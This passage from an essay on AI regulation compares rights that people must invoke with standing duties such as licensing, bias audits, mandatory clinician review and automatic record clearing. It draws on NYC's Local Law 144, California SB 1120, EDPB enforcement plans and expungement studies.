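| Prior assessment | The developer or deployer, sometimes with an authority's approval | A plan to sell or use a system | The authority, if it has to approve the system first |
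| Audit | An auditor, usually hired by the company | A date, such as once a year | Anyone who looks for the report and knows there should be one |
| Mandatory human decision | The deployer's staff | Each decision of a certain kind | An inspector with access to the records |
| Inspection | A regulator | Its own plan, a tip or a random draw | Legislators or public auditors |
| Automatic correction or payment | Whoever holds the record | A date or event in that record | The person, if she knows what she was due |

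The weak point of standing duties, shown in the last column, is that the people they protect may not notice a breach. An applicant who requests an explanation and gets no answer knows that the bank has failed her, but applicants notice nothing if the bank skips a yearly audit.

### Unlawful until justified

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose a very demanding form of prior assessment. A high-risk system would be unlawful until its developer had justified it to a public authority and received a licence. The developer would have to show that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The authority would publish the justification or a summary of it, and periodically reconsider the risks.

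Regulators now usually have to prove that a system breaks the law, often against companies with far more money and expertise. Malgieri and Pasquale add that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and that a late ban can do harm. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, after many people had grown attached to it, and some were distressed to lose it. A licence decision before launch would have avoided the choice between the harm of leaving the chatbot available and the harm of taking it away.

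A licensing authority would not have caught the mistake in the credit file of the woman with the namesake, because no authority reviews individual files. But the licensing authority could have made a date-of-birth check a condition of the licence.

The AI Act's high-risk rules impose some duties that apply without a request. Before selling their systems, developers will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. Malgieri and Pasquale called the Commission's original draft "timid", partly because it did not require developers to publish their justifications. Under the final act, the developer of a hiring or credit-scoring system normally assesses its own compliance, and no authority has to approve the result. These duties now start in December 2027, so there is no record of how well they work. Colorado's legislators repealed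 comparable duties before they took effect.

Critics can object that licensing favours large companies, because gathering the evidence costs a developer roughly the same whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. Malgieri and Pasquale would therefore start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, such as running systems that affect more than a million people. They concede that a small start-up can also do serious harm, for example by scoring students. Any size threshold leaves some people unprotected from companies below it, and lowering the threshold imposes the cost of licensing on more small companies.

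The objection about delay is harder to answer, because the people hurt by delay don't complain either. Suppose a new scoring program would approve 500 creditworthy applicants a month whom loan officers wrongly refuse. If the licence takes a year, 6,000 people go without a loan, and none of them will ever blame the licensing authority. But if the authority approves a bad system, newspapers will eventually report it, so the authority has a reason to be too slow.

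Regulators would also need enough staff and expertise. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest paying for staff through licence fees, like those that drug companies pay to fund the US Food and Drug Administration, though an authority that depends on fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. The staff would have to be able to judge discrimination as well as software. Malgieri and Pasquale accept that the European standards bodies lack some of this expertise and would need investment, but leave the total cost for later research. Developers also retrain their models often, and an authority that reviewed every new version could easily fall behind.

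### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for bias by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

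A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign in American discrimination law. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure. The idea is that candidates will avoid such employers and employers will choose fairer tools to avoid embarrassment.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after New York City's Local Law 144 took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 percent). The researchers could not say that the other employers had broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore have to audit a program that another can use without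 an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use, and outsiders can't see how much weight it gives the score.

The researchers coined the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether its silence is lawful. An employer that posts nothing might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have done the audit, disliked the result, and withheld it. Withholding a bad result can be rational, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, while a published report of bias could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may not have published them.

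Published audits did become more common. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the first six months. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found 116 by early November 2024, though the search was very difficult and the city keeps no central register. Those audits came from only 44 reports, so it is hard to infer the number of employers from the number of audits.

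The audits can miss a good deal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) says the city's guidance does not distinguish between results for a single position and results combined across positions. In this invented example, that distinction determines what the public sees.

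| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5, for women |
| Office | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5, for men |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

An employer that published only the last row would appear perfectly fair, even though the tool selects women for the warehouse half as often as men. The city lets a vendor pool data from many employers for one audit, which can hide a disparity in the same way.

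A candidate who does see a notice can't do much with it. The notice has to include instructions for requesting another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because she has a disability. If she needs the job, she will probably apply anyway.

### Enforcement that waited for complaints

New York City's Local Law 144 put the duty on employers, but the city relied largely on job seekers to report violations. The New York State comptroller audited the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection on its enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the system "ineffective".

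When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Because these companies had published audits, they were probably among the more conscientious.

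*Null Compliance* attributes part of the problem to the law, which it says gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller disagreed. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows such investigations but that the department rarely conducted them.

The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. But it had received very few complaints, and its own hotline was losing most of them. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified.

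The department has since become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, warns companies that Sam Levine, the department's commissioner for the past ten months, has more money and staff and a new research division. The firm advises them to make an inventory of their hiring tools. More inspectors should help with poor audits, but they will still have to find the employers that publish nothing. The city could make that easier by requiring every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. An employer that filed neither would then be in violation, and inspectors could identify it from a list.

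The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. The yearly list published in March contained a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are using more of them or reporting them more fully.

### A clinician for every denial

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers may still use AI to sort or approve requests.

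The patient doesn't have to ask for this, or know that software was involved. The insurer has to arrange it for every such refusal, and the state's insurance regulators can inspect its tools and records. If the insurer breaks the rule, the patient will rarely find out, because refusals by software and by doctors look much the same on paper.

The rule covers only plans that California regulates, which leaves out Medicare Advantage and most plans that large employers fund themselves. It also doesn't set a minimum time for the clinician's review. California already required a licensed professional to make medical-necessity denials when Cigna's doctors were reportedly rejecting claims in batches. The new wording about individual circumstances gives a regulator better grounds to object to this practice, but someone still has to check how long clinicians spend on each review. Insurers' systems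 usually record when a reviewer opens and closes a file, so an inspector could check this without relying on a patient's complaint.

At a later stage, Medicare Advantage insurers that uphold their own denial on appeal must send the case to an independent reviewer, whether or not the patient asks. By the 2024 counts, roughly one prior authorisation denial in 45 should have gone to independent review this way. In HealthCare.gov plans, where patients have to ask, independent reviewers saw about one denial in 14,000. Many of the HealthCare.gov denials were minor billing disputes, but that can hardly account for a roughly 300-fold difference. The Medicare duty doesn't help patients who never make the first appeal.

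### Planned checks on recruitment in Europe

European regulators intend to inspect hiring software without waiting for applicants to complain. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. The authorities will examine tools that screen candidates and check whether employers respect the ban on decisions by software alone and the right of access.

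Recruitment is a sensible choice for inspection, because rejected applicants seldom know that software rejected them and may never think to complain. Inspectors can ask the employer how many applications a person opened, and can look at rejections sent within minutes of an application arriving or in the middle of the night.

National authorities decide whether to take part, so applicants in some countries may see no checks. The results will also depend on the method. In the board's 2024 action on the right of access, 32 authorities gathered answers from 1,185 organisations, largely through questionnaires. A questionnaire can reach many employers with little effort, but an employer that wrongly believes its recruiters are meaningfully involved will report that they are. Visiting a few randomly chosen employers would reveal more about what recruiters do.

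### Clearing criminal records

The effect of removing the burden of invoking is hard to isolate in these examples, because each also differs in other ways from a right that applies only on request. American laws on old criminal records allow a cleaner comparison. Many states let people clear certain convictions after some years without a new offence. A state can require people to apply, or it can use computers to find and clear the eligible records. The benefit is much the same either way, and the state already holds most of the facts it needs.

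Michigan used to clear criminal convictions only on application. An applicant had to get a certified copy of the conviction, be fingerprinted, complete a form before a notary, pay a $50 fee, send copies to the prosecutor, and attend a hearing. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), Prescott and Starr used state police data to show that only 6.5 percent of people had their records cleared within five years of becoming eligible. The reasons they identified included lack of information, fees, effort, lack of a lawyer, and distrust of the courts.

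Within a year, the wages of the people who succeeded were on average more than 22 percent higher than expected from their earlier path, mostly because people with little or no work found better jobs. If everyone stood to gain that much, it would be hard to believe that the other 93.5 percent were indifferent.

Colleen Chien found the same pattern in *America's Paper Prisons* (2020), which examined several American schemes for shortening sentences, restoring voting rights and clearing convictions. Where people had to petition, fewer than 10 percent of those eligible generally got relief.

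Pennsylvania began sealing records automatically in June 2019 and covered more than a million people in the first year. Michigan followed in April 2023. State officials said the change would clear at least one conviction for more than a million people and leave about 400,000 with none. At the old rate, only about 65,000 of a million eligible people would have had their records cleared within five years. The comparison is rough because Michigan had also changed which convictions qualify, but no plausible rule change would explain a gap that large.

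Automatic clearing has its own problems. The software relies on existing records, so it may miss someone who qualifies if a court never entered the outcome of a case or recorded a name differently from the police. It may also clear a conviction that doesn't qualify, and Michigan law requires courts to reinstate such convictions. Private background-check companies may keep selling old copies of a record after the state clears it. People often don't hear that their record has been cleared, so they may keep avoiding jobs they could get.

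Legislators can also write exclusions into the rules. Pennsylvania at first refused to seal convictions if the person still owed court fines or costs, which kept out many poor people who otherwise qualified. The legislature dropped that condition in 2020. The program had made the condition's effect easy to see, because officials could count exactly who was excluded. With petitions, officials could not have told those people apart from everyone else who never applied.

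The wage gains are less certain than the numbers of people covered. *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) studied a Californian county where officials reduced old felonies to misdemeanours in a nearly random order, without waiting for requests. People who had probably asked for the change found more work afterwards, but the larger group who had not asked did not benefit on average. *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (2024), by the same economists, examined several ways of removing records and again found no average improvement, except in gig work, where platforms check records but often don't interview.

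These findings suggest that the 22 percent rise in earnings in Michigan is partly a selection effect. People may apply to clear their records when they are already looking for work, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. Defenders of rights on request can fairly say that the people who apply are those with the most to gain. But a clean record can also help someone rent a flat or volunteer at a child's school, and wages don't measure those benefits.

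### Automatic payment and correction

Automatic payment works in much the same way when a company's own data show what it owes. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found in 2017 that customers got compensation in only about one in seven cases of slow repairs, late installations or missed appointments. Under a voluntary scheme that began in 2019, the largest broadband companies credit customers' accounts without waiting for a claim. The initial rate was £8 for each day a repair was overdue. Australia likewise refunded Robodebt payments without making victims apply.

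These schemes need a fact that the company can't easily dispute, such as the date of a repair. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan has no record of the error, because it believes the refusal was right.

Once somebody has found the error, though, the law can spare her the remaining steps. Suppose the woman with the namesake gets her credit file corrected. Under American law, the bureau doesn't have to tell recent recipients that it deleted a false entry unless she asks it to and names them. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, it must pass the correction on to everyone who received the data unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A legislature could also require the bank to reconsider its refusal when the correction arrives. She would then have to prove her case only to the bureau and not again to the bank.

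### Complaints as alarms

Standing duties need enforcement, and complaints show enforcers where to look with little effort on their part. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz asked why the US Congress seemed to spend so little time supervising government agencies. They distinguished *police patrols*, in which legislators examine a sample of an agency's work, from *fire alarms*, in which legislators give citizens and interest groups a way to complain and then respond. Legislators on patrol spend most of their time on work that is in order and still miss most violations. With fire alarms, the people affected look for violations and bear much of the cost.

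The argument carries over to AI. An authority with twenty inspectors can't examine every employer's software, but rejected applicants come across all of it. Even if very few complain, the authority may hear about a widespread fault. If each of $n$ victims complains independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one complaint is:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If one victim in a thousand complains, a system that wrongs 5,000 people has a 99 percent chance of producing at least one complaint, while an employer that wrongs 20 people has a 2 percent chance. Relying on complaints to reveal problems therefore works much better for large systems than for small ones. Victims must also know that something happened, which is why rejected job applicants are a poor source of complaints. Finally, an overseer must act. Tribunals raised the alarm about Robodebt hundreds of times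 while the government continued the scheme.

Bias in who complains causes more trouble when an authority uses complaint counts to decide where to send inspectors. Suppose the racial gap that Raval found among fraud victims also holds for borrowers. One lender wrongs 1,000 people in an area with no Black residents, and 10 percent of them complain. Another wrongs 2,000 people in an entirely Black area, and 4 percent complain. The authority receives 100 complaints about the first lender and 80 about the second, so it inspects the first, even though the second wronged twice as many people.

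An authority that knew the two complaint rates could correct for this by dividing 80 by 0.04, which gives the true 2,000. It usually doesn't know the rates, but it can estimate them by inspecting some companies at random, including ones nobody has complained about, and comparing what it finds with the complaints it received. Random inspections also keep companies from assuming they can safely mistreat customers who rarely complain. New York City's department, by contrast, treated the lack of complaints as a sign that employers were complying.

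Even a well-run authority would not make individual rights unnecessary. Someone whose record the clearing program missed because of a misspelt name needs a way to report the error, and so does the woman with the namesake, whose bank may have passed every audit. Individual rights also express the respect for the person that Kaminski and Urban emphasise. In an experiment for *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students work towards a goal that the experimenter set. Students who could give their opinion beforehand judged the procedure fairest. Those who could speak only after the goal was set still judged it fairer than students who had no say, though their opinion could no longer change anything. People evidently value being heard for its own sake. A company could exploit this by offering an appeal form that makes users more content without changing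 any of its decisions to refuse them.
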